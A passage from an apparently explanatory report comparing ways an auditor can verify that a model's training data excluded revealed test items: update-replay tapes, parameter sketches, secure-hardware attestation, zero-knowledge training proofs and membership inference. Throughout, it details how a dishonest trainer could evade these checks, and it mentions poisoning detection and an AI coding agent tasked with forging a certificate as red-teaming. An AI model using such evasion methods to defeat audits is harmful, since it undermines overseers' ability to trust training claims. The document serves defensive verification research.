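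The auditor's 500 items total 100,000 tokens, which is 0.02% of one GPT-2 segment and about 1/250 the size of the 5% addition. The whole test set would fill a fifth of one batch out of 18,000. An auditor who replayed one random segment would have a 1 in 18 chance of picking the right one, and would then have to detect the test set's effect among a thousand batches, despite hardware noise. Choi and colleagues report no test of an addition this small. They write that their defences would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments, and that the protocol therefore can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors. A trainer could also hide an addition by leaving out an equal amount of declared data, which would make the movement of the weights look normal, or by secretly lowering the learning rate for a while.

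Choi and colleagues had in mind an auditor who doesn't know what the trainer may have added, but an auditor of revealed items has the advantage of knowing exactly which 500 items to look for. It could compute their memorisation scores at every checkpoint and look for a sudden rise, using unseen items of the same kind for comparison. If the scores of 300 of the 500 rose by more than the median rise among the unseen items, chance would be a very poor explanation. Choi and colleagues list detecting a particular data point as one of an auditor's possible aims, but they report no experiment with hidden items. Finding no rise would be weak evidence that the items weren't used in training, because the effect fades and the next checkpoint might be hundreds of steps away.

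All of this requires the owner to give the auditor its data, code and checkpoints, and the auditor needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

### A record of every update

In the Training Witnesses system, Liu and Sharma replay single updates on the trainer's own machine while training is still under way. A program called the prover runs beside the training code and writes a certificate, or "tape". The tape opens with a session number that can't be reused, a hash of the starting weights and optimizer state, and a hash of the update function f, the compiled code that turns one set of weights into the next. For every update, the prover does the following:

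1. It records short fingerprints of the current weights and optimizer state, and two hashes of the batch.
2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. It hashes these entries, together with the tape so far, to get a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.01 or less, it checks the update.
4. To check an update, it runs f again on the same weights, state and batch. It compares the fingerprint of the resulting weights, the entire optimizer state, and one randomly chosen weight with what the training code produced.
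5. It signs the entry with a key that it uses only once, and links it to the previous entry with a hash.

The trainer has to commit to the result of an update before it can learn whether that update will be checked, so it can't limit its cheating to unchecked updates. Replaying one update on the same machine also avoids most of the noise that builds up over a thousand steps on different hardware. In a short trial with a 100-million-parameter model, training was bit-for-bit identical with and without the system. If the prover happens to check the update that contains the 500 items, it should find a mismatch, however small the items' effect is.

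### The parameter sketch

Hashing billions of weights at every update would be slow, so the prover first shrinks each weight matrix by multiplying it by a fixed, narrower matrix with random entries. It then hashes the product, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch. For example, multiplying a row of three weights, (3, 0, 3), by a single column, (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), gives 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. Changing any one weight changes the product, but changing two can leave it the same, as with (4, 0, 1). If the narrow matrix has l columns, any change that preserves a row's sketch must alter at least l + 1 weights in that row.

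The sketch links each update to the next because the sketch after update 7,000 must equal the one before update 7,001. A trainer who swaps in different weights between the two will create a visible mismatch. An auditor who has the finished model can also compute its sketch and check whether it appears on the tape.

But the sketch does not reveal a gradient step on undeclared items if the trainer takes it inside an update. The altered weights that the prover records at the end of that update match the weights at the start of the next one, so the chain is unbroken. Only replaying the update can show that the declared batch does not produce those weights.

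Liu and Sharma tested the sketch by altering finished models. It almost always detected random changes to the weights of a 100-million-parameter model. They also had an optimizer search for changes that would alter the model's output on chosen sequences without affecting the sketch or the model's behaviour on training text. The sketch detected every attempt they plot. The sketch therefore makes it hard to train a model honestly and then quietly edit in the test answers, but these tests don't cover items that went in during an update.

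### Searching the tape for an item

One of the two hashes of each batch is a cryptographic hash of the whole batch, which feeds into the choice of which updates to check so that the choice depends on the data. The other is a list of rolling hashes, one for every window of a fixed number of tokens. To find out whether an item is in the declared data, the auditor computes the rolling hashes of the item's windows and searches the tape for them. An accidental match could cause a false alarm but couldn't hide an exact copy. Since the tape lists every window, the auditor doesn't need a sorted tree to show that an item is absent. At an assumed 8 bytes per hash, the list for an update run of 50 billion tokens would take up 400 GB.

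Liu and Sharma distinguish an inclusion query, which asks whether the trainer used a sample, from an exclusion query, which asks whether it left the sample out. How much they claim to certify depends on what the trainer discloses:

- With open training, the auditor has the data, the code and the weights. It can verify the training data and confirm that the evaluation items are not in it.
- With open weights only, it can confirm that the evaluation items are not in the training data, but it can't verify what that data was.
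- If the model is available only through an API, the system certifies neither.

The owner in the worked case would therefore have to let the auditor, or a machine that both sides trust, handle version 2's weights. Otherwise nobody could check that the tape belongs to the model.

The tape may also reveal more than an owner who wants confidentiality would accept. Liu and Sharma describe it as preserving privacy, but it lists the rolling hashes in order, and as they define those hashes, a reader can work out tokens from neighbouring values. Take the text 4719 again, with the three-digit windows 471 and 719. Ten times 471 minus 719 is 3,991, which equals 4 × 1,000 − 9, and no other pair of digits gives that result. Anyone with the two hashes can work out that 4 left the window and 9 entered it. Their larger tests use a vocabulary of 100,288 tokens, which gives about 10 billion pairs, so if the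 prime in the hash is much larger than that, nearly every difference should match only one pair. Hashing each value again with SHA-256 would prevent the subtraction, but someone who knew one window could still find the next token by trying the whole vocabulary, then repeat the process for later tokens.

### Tests and overheads

Liu and Sharma added, removed and substituted training sequences, spread the changes evenly over the run, and checked 1% of updates. The detection rates closely matched their theoretical estimates, and were nearly 100% for amounts of change that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. Their system caught additions that Choi and colleagues' memorisation test could not.

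The largest model in the timing tests had 2.02 billion parameters, split across two GPUs. Training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The main sources of overhead were copying the optimizer state out of the GPU in case of a check, and waiting for the tape to be written. Liu and Sharma found that the overhead grew smoothly from 100 million to 2 billion parameters, but training a frontier model takes thousands of GPUs rather than two.

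The auditor's part is cheap. It checks the tape as a stream on a single processor core, without repeating any training.

### How often a check finds a few bad updates

The additions in these tests were spread evenly, which is the easy case for random checks. If the prover checks a random fraction p of all updates and a check always exposes a bad one, the probability of catching at least one of k bad updates is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

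| Bad updates | Caught, checking 1% | Caught, checking 10% | Caught, checking 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 299 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the trainer puts all 500 items into one update, the prover would have to check 95% of all updates to have a 95% chance of finding it, which takes nearly as much computation as training the model again. Even if the trainer goes through the items ten times, using one update each time, a random check of 1% of updates would miss all ten about 90% of the time.

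The soundness theorem guarantees much less than the table. It states that a tape with at least k invalid updates passes with probability at most ε̄ᵏ where, apart from a negligible term,

ε̄ = 1 − p × g/N

N is the number of weights in the model, and g is the smallest number of weights a change must alter for the sketch to miss it. Suppose p is 1%, N is 2.02 billion and g is 1,000. Then ε̄ is about 1 − 0.000000005, and even for 500 bad updates the theorem guarantees only about a 2.5 in a million chance of detection.

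The bound is so weak because it allows for a trainer who shapes every bad update to leave both the sketch and the optimizer state unchanged. A replay could then expose the update only through the one randomly chosen weight. An ordinary gradient step on the test items normally changes the optimizer state, which the replay compares in full. When that state changes, the proof gives 0.99 per update, and the first column of percentages in the table applies. I don't expect many trainers to manage the worst case, but no theorem rules it out.

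A trainer could also restart the run whenever a check catches cheating. Liu and Sharma prevent this by allowing one attempt per session number and treating an abandoned run as a failure. They add that if 1% of updates are checked, a cheating trainer would need about 100 full training runs to pass. That figure is right only if the checks miss the cheating in 1% of runs, which requires about 460 bad updates per run. With a single bad update, the first run would pass 99% of the time.

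### The prover, the update function and the starting weights

The prover runs on a machine that the trainer controls, so the auditor needs a reason to trust its output. In their proofs, Liu and Sharma assume a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly. That would be too slow in practice, so their implementation instead uses an obfuscated program with signing keys scrambled into its code. They call it an engineering assumption that the trainer can't extract the code, imitate it or change it unnoticed.

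A trainer who extracted the keys could sign an entirely fictional tape. The randomness of the checks and the continuity of the weights between updates also depend on this program. There is little evidence that it would resist attack. Liu and Sharma gave the software to an AI coding agent running the model Kimi K3 and asked it to forge a certificate, which it had not managed to do after eight hours. They call this minimal red-teaming and say they did not carry out a full professional audit. A frontier developer could assign a team of engineers to the problem for months.

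A trainer could also hide the test items in the update function f by building them in as constants. Every replay would run the same f and give the same result, so no check would fail. Liu and Sharma therefore measure the size of the compiled function, because one that contained the whole training set would be enormous. But 100,000 tokens of test items, at 17 bits each, take up only about 210 kB. A size limit would have to be very tight to exclude them, so the auditor would do better to inspect the code.

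The starting weights could also encode the test items, and the proof does not cover those weights. Liu and Sharma assume that the auditor would notice anything suspicious in them, which seems optimistic when there are billions of weights. If version 2 continues from version 1, a commitment made before the audit solves the problem. If the owner trains version 2 from scratch, a seed computed from the data solves it.

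### Training inside secure hardware

Secure hardware could replace the obfuscated program. A trusted execution environment can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program it loaded, and the auditor can check the signature against the manufacturer's keys. *Atlas* (2025), which presents a framework for recording how developers build models, describes an early scheme of this kind called Laminator.

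 It ties hashes of the training data and the finished model to such a statement.

Laminator keeps the whole computation inside a processor's enclave, which is impractical for large language models. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a protected virtual machine on an Intel processor, connected to an NVIDIA H100 GPU with its own protected mode. The training data is too large for protected memory and stays on an ordinary disk, where the owner could alter it at any time. The system therefore hashes each record as the training program reads it, and multiplies the hashes together so that the product does not depend on the reading order. The final attestation covers this product, the settings, the model's design and the finished weights.

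This removes the sampling problem. The system measures every record that the program reads, so a single undeclared batch changes the total. The total can't be used to check individual items, but the same machine could build the sorted tree of windows and attest that the tree and the total came from the same data. That would also show whether the leaves are in order. Chantasantitam and colleagues don't build such a tree, though they do attest that two different hashes belong to one dataset.

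They trained GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and fine-tuned three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters by adjusting only a small share of the weights. They report less than 11% overhead for common operations, compared with the same protected machine without their measurements. The overhead is larger for work that mostly consists of reading data. With the data on disk, computing a simple statistic over a large collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332.

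Larger runs need many GPUs. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA's protected mode can encrypt the links between the GPUs of one system, and the GPUs release their keys only after the attestation succeeds. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, still consider it impractical to train today's large models entirely in protected hardware, partly because many kinds of accelerator lack consistent support for it. When they trained a small image model inside a processor's enclave, the job took 211 seconds instead of 6.8.

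Their alternative is to train on ordinary GPUs and use the enclave only for checking. In their setting, a customer supplies the data for fine-tuning and wants to know whether a cloud provider used it as agreed. The provider divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few steps, and commits to the values at the edges of every block. The customer then picks blocks at random, and an enclave recomputes them without showing the customer any weights. This made training 11% to 28% slower for a 14-billion-parameter model and 18% to 36% slower for an 8-billion-parameter one. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a protected processor holds the model and spot-checks the work of an unprotected GPU.

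The arithmetic in the table applies again to random checking, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker's best strategy is to tamper with as few blocks as possible. They suggest that a customer worried about poisoned data check the first layers at every step, which takes much less computation than recomputing the whole model. A provider who expected this could train only the later layers on the undeclared items. The customer would have to keep its choice of blocks secret until the provider had committed to the whole run.

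In *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026), Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues point out that full attestation in existing systems covers the program only as it was when it started. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a machine-learning library could later replace the weights or redirect the computation without changing the attestation. The system they propose monitors the program's memory writes as it runs. They tested it on small classifiers answering requests, not on training, and the time per request rose by a factor of 1.07 for decision trees and 2.13 for small neural networks.

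Both papers by this group also exclude physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between processor and memory. It may be reasonable for a customer who rents a machine in someone else's data centre to assume that other tenants won't carry out such attacks. In the worked case, however, the auditor is trying to check the model's owner, who may also own the building and the machines. The auditor could ask for the training to take place in a data centre run by a third party, but would then have to trust that party to keep the owner's engineers away from the hardware.

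## Zero-knowledge proofs that training was carried out as stated

With a zero-knowledge proof of training, the auditor would not have to trust a chip maker or the people who control the building. In its full form, the proof also covers every update, so the trainer gains nothing by packing all 500 items into one batch. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works. The trainer publishes commitments to a dataset and a model, then proves that it holds a dataset and model matching them, and that a stated learning algorithm produced that model from that dataset.

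According to Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, earlier protocols prove that the final model came from the training data and a random seed, one iteration after another. If version 2 continues from version 1, there is no random start, and the starting weights need a commitment of their own. In the notation used above for a single update, the trainer of version 2 has to prove that it knows a dataset D and a series of states (θ₀, s₀) to (θₙ, sₙ) such that:

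- D, the starting state (θ₀, s₀) and the final weights θₙ match three published commitments.
- For every i from 0 to n − 1, (θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ), where dᵢ is the batch that a public rule picks from D.

The proof hides the data and the weights, but usually not the training procedure f. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that this procedure is often a trade secret, and that these proofs reveal it because the checking algorithm has it built in.

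### One update inside the proof

Proof systems do arithmetic on whole numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a large prime, so the trainer must convert fractions to fixed-point numbers. The earlier example had a weight of 0.50, a gradient of 2 and a step size of 0.01. At a scale of 1,000, these become 500, 2,000 and 10. The product of the gradient and the step size is then 20,000, which is a thousand times too large. The trainer divides it by 1,000 to get 20, then subtracts that from 500 to get the new weight, 480.

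The proof system cannot directly divide and round, so the trainer supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, and proves that 20,000 = 1,000q + r and that r lies between 0 and 999. Garg and colleagues note that this correction has to follow each multiplication, which adds a lot of work.

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, and each entry in a matrix product is a long sum. With the sumcheck protocol, the trainer can prove that such a sum is correct without the auditor having to add it up. Suppose the trainer claims that multiplying the lists (3, 1, 2, 4) and (2, 5, 1, 3) term by term and adding the results gives 25.

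1. The trainer draws a straight line from each number in the first half of a list to its partner in the second half. For the first list, the lines are 3 − t and 1 + 3t. For the second, they are 2 − t and 5 − 2t. Setting t to 0 gives the first halves, and setting it to 1 gives the second halves.
2. The trainer sends p(t) = (3 − t)(2 − t) + (1 + 3t)(5 − 2t) = 11 + 8t − 5t². The auditor checks that p(0) + p(1) = 11 + 14 = 25.
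3. The auditor picks a random t, say 4. The lists shrink to (−1, 13) and (−2, −3), and the trainer now has to prove that they give p(4) = −37.
4. They repeat this with the shorter lists. If the next random number is 2, a single product is left, 27 × (−4) = −108, and the auditor checks 27 and −4 against the commitments to the original lists.

If the trainer had claimed 26, it would have had to send a different quadratic in the second step. Two different quadratics agree for at most two values of t, so a random t almost certainly leaves the trainer with another false claim to prove. The same is true at each later step, down to the last product. With a prime of about 256 bits, the chance that a false claim passes is negligible. In practice, a hash of the proof so far can supply the random numbers, so the auditor does not have to take part.

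Every round halves the lists, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. The auditor can check one random combination of the matrix's rows and columns instead of a separate proof for each entry. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) also stacks matrix products of the same shape from different layers and updates. Stacking 1,024 of them adds only 10 rounds.

Between matrix products, a network applies functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such functions are hard to express with only additions and multiplications. In the usual solution, called a lookup, both sides agree on a table of every valid input with its output, and the trainer proves that each pair it used is in the table. For 16-bit numbers, the table has 65,536 rows. For ReLU, zkDL instead has the trainer commit to the size and sign of each input. An input of −7 has size 7 and sign 0, while 7 has size 7 and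 sign 1. The output is the size times the sign, and the gradient passed back is the incoming gradient times the sign.

The backward pass, which computes the gradients, needs the same tools but uses them more, since each matrix product in the forward pass leads to two more. The trainer has to account for every intermediate number. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a review with its own measurements, reports that proving one fine-tuning update of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The proof fits on an 80 GB GPU only because the prover works through one layer at a time.

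### From one update to a whole run

The proofs of successive updates join up through the commitments, since each update has to start from the weights with which the last one ended. To avoid sending thousands of proofs, the trainer can fold them together. Suppose it has two claims of the same form, y₁ = Ax₁ and y₂ = Ax₂. The auditor picks a random number r, and the trainer proves only that

y₁ + r·y₂ = A(x₁ + r·x₂)

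If either claim is false, this equation holds for at most one value of r. The trainer can fold a third claim into the result, then a fourth, until a single claim covers the whole training run. Real training updates multiply secret values by each other, so folding schemes must also carry an error term from one round to the next.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that combines the proofs for individual updates into a single certificate. The paper claims that if the trainer swaps in a sample that the agreed policy does not allow, skips or reorders updates, or changes the settings, the proof fails except with negligible probability.

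Because the proof covers every update, even a single batch of test items used in training must appear in the committed dataset, however little it changes the weights. Two early zero-knowledge systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, lack this guarantee. They prove only randomly chosen iterations, so the earlier arithmetic for random checks applies to them.

### The same dataset in both proofs

Garg and colleagues point out that a verifier can then ask for proofs of other properties of the committed dataset. In the worked case, the owner would attach a non-membership proof for each item. If the absence check concerns whole records, both kinds of proof can use the root of the same sorted tree, with the training proof opening the records in each batch against it.

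Overlapping windows complicate this, because the training proof uses records and the absence check uses a tree of windows. The trainer has to prove that the tree contains every window of every record used in the training proof, which is the kind of link that Sharma's thesis lacked. A 50-billion-token update has about 50 billion windows. At 4 bytes per token, a 50-token window takes up 200 bytes, which SHA-256 processes in four blocks. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) estimates 7,500 constraints per block and a proving speed of a million constraints per second on each GPU. On those figures, proving the hashes alone would take 1,024 GPUs about 17 days. A hash function designed for such proofs, such as Poseidon, should reduce this to under a day, though the trainer would still have to prove that each hash is in the tree.

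The owner might avoid the second tree by checking the data while proving the updates. An admission policy like the one in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* could exclude any sample that contains one of the auditor's 75,500 windows. The auditor would have to supply the windows before the owner produced the proof, and the check would still catch only exact copies.

### Exact equality and forged logs

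An auditor who replays training has to allow for hardware noise. A trainer can exploit that tolerance through data forging, which means replacing a batch in the log with another that gives nearly the same update. Suppose a batch containing test items moved a weight from 0.5000 to 0.4800, and the trainer finds clean text that would have moved it to 0.4801. The auditor might well accept the clean text. A zero-knowledge proof requires an exact match, so if weights are represented as integers at a scale of 10,000, the results are 4,800 and 4,801 and the proof fails.

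This exactness applies to the fixed-point calculation, but GPUs normally train in floating point, where the result depends on the order of the additions. If the owner trains version 2 in the normal way and then proves a fixed-point copy of the run, the copy will end at slightly different weights. The owner can then either release the weights from the fixed-point run or ask the auditor to accept a near match, which brings back the tolerance that a forger needs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* states its guarantee "under quantization/approximation tolerances", so an auditor should find out how wide those tolerances are.

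The proof establishes that training on the committed data produces the released weights, but not that the trainer actually trained on that data. If some clean dataset produces exactly the same weights, the proven statement is true even if the trainer used the test items. This is mostly harmless, because the model is identical to one from a clean run. It would matter if the trainer could choose or order the clean data to steer the weights towards the test answers. The auditor can limit this by requiring the data order to come from a seed computed from the dataset, as in Choi and colleagues' protocol.

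### What trainers can prove today

The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. The systems in the table ran on different hardware and at different security levels, so their times are only a rough guide to their relative speed.

| System | Training proved | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, 262,144 records with 1,024 features | 70 minutes for the whole run |
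| Sun and colleagues (zkDL) | 8-layer network, 10 million parameters, batches of 64 | Under 1 second per update, on a GPU |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues (Kaizen) | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes per update |
| *VeriLoRA* | Fine-tuning of models with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds per update, on one A100 GPU with 80 GB |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Fine-tuning on 2,048 tokens, model size not reported | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per update, on two to four 80 GB GPUs |

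Garg and colleagues' training run took about one second, or 11.5 seconds in the larger number format that their proof requires. The proof took 518 seconds for the training and 3,690 seconds for checks on the data. The data checks don't depend on the model, so a trainer can reuse them to train a second model or to prove something else about the dataset. Verification took about 27 seconds, and the proof was less than 350 MB, under a tenth of the size of the dataset.

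Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) presented Kaizen in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. The figure of 15 minutes comes from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Xia and colleagues collected the figures for both fine-tuning systems from the systems' authors.

*VeriLoRA* (2025) scales to models with billions of parameters because it proves only training by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a model's weight matrices and, for each one, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while two thin matrices of rank 8 have 65,536 in total. The proof still has to cover the full model's forward and backward passes, but because the large matrices never change, a single commitment to them works for every update.

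If version 2 is version 1 with 10,000 LoRA updates, proving them at 122 to 249 seconds each would take one GPU 14 to 29 days. Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on batches of 2,048 tokens and measured 253 seconds per update for a 7-billion-parameter model and 327 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, or 29 and 38 days for all 10,000. Taotao Wang worked on both papers, so this wasn't an outside replication. Proving an update of the smaller model took about 11,000 times as long as performing it, whereas the VeriLoRA paper reported a ratio of about 1,000.

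The auditor would also need time to check the proofs. The proof of one update to the 7-billion-parameter model took 40 seconds to check, so 10,000 separate proofs would take 4.6 days.

Ten thousand updates of 2,048 tokens cover 20 million tokens, but the hypothetical update in the worked case has 50 billion. At 253 seconds for every 2,048 tokens, proving it would take one GPU about 196 years. The trainer knows all the weights once training is over, so it can prove different updates on different GPUs at the same time, and a thousand GPUs would finish in about ten weeks. A large developer could afford that. But the calculation is for a 7-billion-parameter model whose owner trains only an adapter, and the owner of a frontier model may want to change all the weights.

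Better hardware will help, though probably less than the speed-ups reported for individual steps suggest. One system in Xia and colleagues' review made sumcheck almost 8 times as fast, but the whole proof became only 1.27 to 1.64 times as fast, because other steps then took up most of the time. Of 20 hardware designs they examined, only three had been tested on a machine-learning model or circuit, and all three tests used convolutional networks, which are used mainly for images.

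### A proposal for frontier models

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the high costs belong to current methods rather than to zero-knowledge proofs as such. They propose a system for pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of a language model's training, and estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, they expect the trainer's costs to rise by 2% to 10%. At first sight this is hard to square with a slowdown of thousands of times, but their system does not prove every update:

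1. Before training, the trainer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a description of the training procedure.
2. During training, it commits to six sets of intermediate values per layer at every update. Devices on the network cables hash the traffic between machines, so the trainer can't invent a run that never took place.
3. Once these records are frozen, the auditor picks some updates at random, and some operations and entries within them. The trainer re-runs those parts and proves that the chosen entries are right.

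Unlike earlier systems, this one would check the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs actually performed, at an estimated 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition. Checking every entry would still take too long, so the auditor samples 4,605 entries from each matrix product. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 10⁻²⁰. Proving one complete update this way would take about 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. Proving every update in a run of 100,000 would take 80 years and cost $1.4 billion, compared with an assumed training budget of $100 million. In the proposal's example of a realistic audit, the trainer proves just 10 complete updates and thousands of smaller pieces, for about $326,000.

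That level of checking suits their first goal, which is to stop developers from understating how much computing they used. By their formula for extra data, 49 random checks give the auditor a 99% chance of catching a trainer who hides 10% more data. For the 500 test items in an update of 50 billion tokens, the same formula gives about 2.3 million checks, probably more than the number of updates in the run. They acknowledge that if a single update is bad, the chance of catching it is only about the number of updates sampled divided by the total.

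With the network devices, the auditor could detect a whole extra update by counting, because it would produce more traffic than the log accounts for. Replacing a declared batch with the test items would be safer for the trainer. That update would be computed correctly, but its input would not be in the committed dataset. To catch this, the auditor could open the inputs of many more updates, since each opening needs only a few Merkle paths. But the trainer could then leave the declared input in place and add the items' effect to the weights directly, and the auditor would have to sample that update to find out.

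The proposal also depends on components that nobody has yet built or shown to work. Its values in the comparison with earlier systems are targets that nobody has measured. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass in ordinary floating point for a network of even a million parameters, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that a fundamental obstacle to such a proof would force them to redesign the protocol. The system also needs training to be exactly repeatable. The researchers achieved this for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, with a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2%, but one common way of splitting a model across GPUs still lacks an efficient repeatable method.

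A trainer could also try to pass off cheating as a hardware fault. By their estimate, a run of this size would suffer between 100 and 1,000 silent hardware errors. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, in which different parts of the network process different tokens. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a paper on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tentatively favors re-running sampled work on isolated machines, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they mature.

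In the proposal, the trainer keeps its training procedure secret, so it could hide test items inside the procedure. To prevent this, the checking program accepts only procedures built from a fixed list of operations, such as matrix products and standard activation functions. An auditor can read that list without learning how the model is built. This restriction would be useful even in smaller systems.

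### The base model and the served model

A LoRA proof takes the base model's weights as given. Suppose that after the audit the owner trains a new base model on data that includes the 500 items, and commits to it. The owner then fine-tunes that model on a clean dataset and proves every update. The proof is valid and the non-membership proofs for the fine-tuning data all pass, yet version 2 was trained on the items. Garg and colleagues suggest using their method to prove the training of a small model on top of a large model's outputs, which would leave the same gap.

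The owner can close the gap by committing to the base model before the audit or by proving the base model's training as well. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose to begin with pre-training partly because nobody can fully verify a model built on an unverified base. None of the fine-tuning systems in the table proves the base model's training. A proof of the training steps also doesn't show whether the fine-tuning data includes the outputs of another model that saw the items.

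The auditor also has to know that the model it tests is the one in the proof. If the owner hands over the weights, the auditor can check them against the commitment. If only an API is available, the owner has to prove that each answer came from the committed weights. Xia and colleagues cite 803 seconds as the time needed to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed 2,048 tokens. At that rate, the proof for the 100,000 tokens in the auditor's questions would take about 11 hours, and the answers would add to that.

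Finally, the software has to implement the proof that the paper describes. Xia and colleagues tested a reworked public release of zkLLM, a system for proving that a model produced a given answer. They found that they could change the weights alone and the proof still passed, because the code did not tie the weights' values to the claim being proved. An owner who used that code could have committed to one model and run another, so an auditor should have the software inspected and tested with false proofs.

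### Proving a loss instead of a training run

Liang and colleagues prove a property of the finished model, which avoids the computation needed to prove its training updates. In zkLLMPoT, the auditor first chooses a measure, such as the model's average error in predicting the next token, and a range of acceptable values. The trainer then commits to the weights. After that, the auditor chooses the test sequences, and the trainer proves what value the committed model gets on them.

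The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took. For the operations that Liang and colleagues measured, a proof on 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model of 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second. Liang and colleagues call this a proof of training, but it proves how well a model predicts certain text and doesn't cover the training steps or the dataset. They state that it differs from Garg and colleagues' version.

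The order of events is meant to prevent the trainer from fitting the model to the test. This works for sequences the trainer has never seen, but not for revealed items, which the owner had long before it committed to version 2.

The auditor could still use the method by asking for a proof of the model's loss on each of the 500 items. Liang and colleagues mention such a check, since an unusually low loss on a sequence is a common sign that a model has memorised it. At 131 seconds per item, the proofs for a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 hours. The auditor could then be sure of the loss figures without seeing the weights, but would still have to judge whether an ordinary loss on an item is good evidence that the model never trained on it.

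## Whether tests of the finished model can show that an item was absent

Liang and colleagues' method would give the auditor version 2's exact loss on every revealed item. Membership inference means using such measurements to work out whether a model was trained on a particular text. If it were reliable, the auditor could skip the training proofs and inspect the model instead.

The simplest method is to set a loss threshold and treat any text that falls below it as one the model was trained on. Suppose the threshold is 2.0. The question about Mira's honey uses everyday words in a familiar pattern, so a model that was never trained on it might have a loss of 1.6 and be wrongly flagged. Training on a question about an obscure enzyme might lower the loss from 3.4 to 2.6, and the method would miss it. Other methods try to correct for this. Min-K% Prob, for instance, uses only a text's least likely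 tokens, because a model that has memorised the text should give few of its tokens very low probabilities.

### The false-positive rate

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that these methods can't soundly prove even that a model did train on a text. The accuser has to show that the test would rarely flag a model that hadn't trained on the text. Measuring how often that happens means training many copies of the model without the text and counting how many the test flags. An outsider doesn't have the data or the training procedure, and retraining a large model many times would be far too expensive anyway.

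The usual substitute is to run the test on other texts that the model can't have seen, such as articles published after its training cutoff. Zhang and colleagues show that this can greatly underestimate the false-positive rate. Suppose that half of all models trained without a text x have a loss of 0 on it by chance, and the other half have a loss of 1. All of them have a loss of 1 on every other unseen text. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would then have a measured false-positive rate of zero on the other texts, but its true rate for x would be 50%.

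New articles also differ from old ones in topic and style, and a published text influences other texts. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the Harry Potter books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to an equally common name that J.K. Rowling might have chosen instead.

An auditor can calculate the false-positive rate if the tested text was chosen at random. Suppose the auditor picks one of 1,000 possible codes at random, adds it to an item, and later ranks all 1,000 by version 2's loss. If version 2's training did not depend on that choice, the probability that the real code is among the ten with the lowest loss is at most 10 in 1,000. In general, the probability that the real code is among the k with the lowest loss, out of N, is at most k/N.

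An owner could delete such codes, but the auditor can instead randomise which items it reveals. It could write 1,000 items before the first audit, reveal 500 chosen at random, and keep the other 500 sealed. If nothing from the revealed half reached version 2's training data, any difference between version 2's losses on the two halves is due to chance. An auditor can arrange this because it writes its own items, which is seldom possible for people who suspect that a model was trained on their published work.

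### What a negative result is worth

Passing a test supports the claim that an item was absent from the training data only if the test would probably have detected its presence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the owner trained on the test items, and the test wrongly flags 5% of owners who didn't. A pass lowers that probability to 17% if the test catches 80% of owners who did, but only to 49% if it catches 10% of them.

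The auditor can't use the sealed items to measure how often the test would catch a cheating owner. That would require models that did train on the items, and the result would depend on the number of copies, their wording, and how much training came afterwards. The auditor doesn't know what a cheating owner would choose for each of these.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest share of items that a test can detect. It assumes a false-positive rate of 5% and an 80% chance of detection:

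α ≈ 2.486 ÷ (e × √m)

Here m is the number of items tested, and e is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen items' scores. With 500 revealed and 500 sealed items, m is effectively 250, because the average for unseen items is also an estimate.

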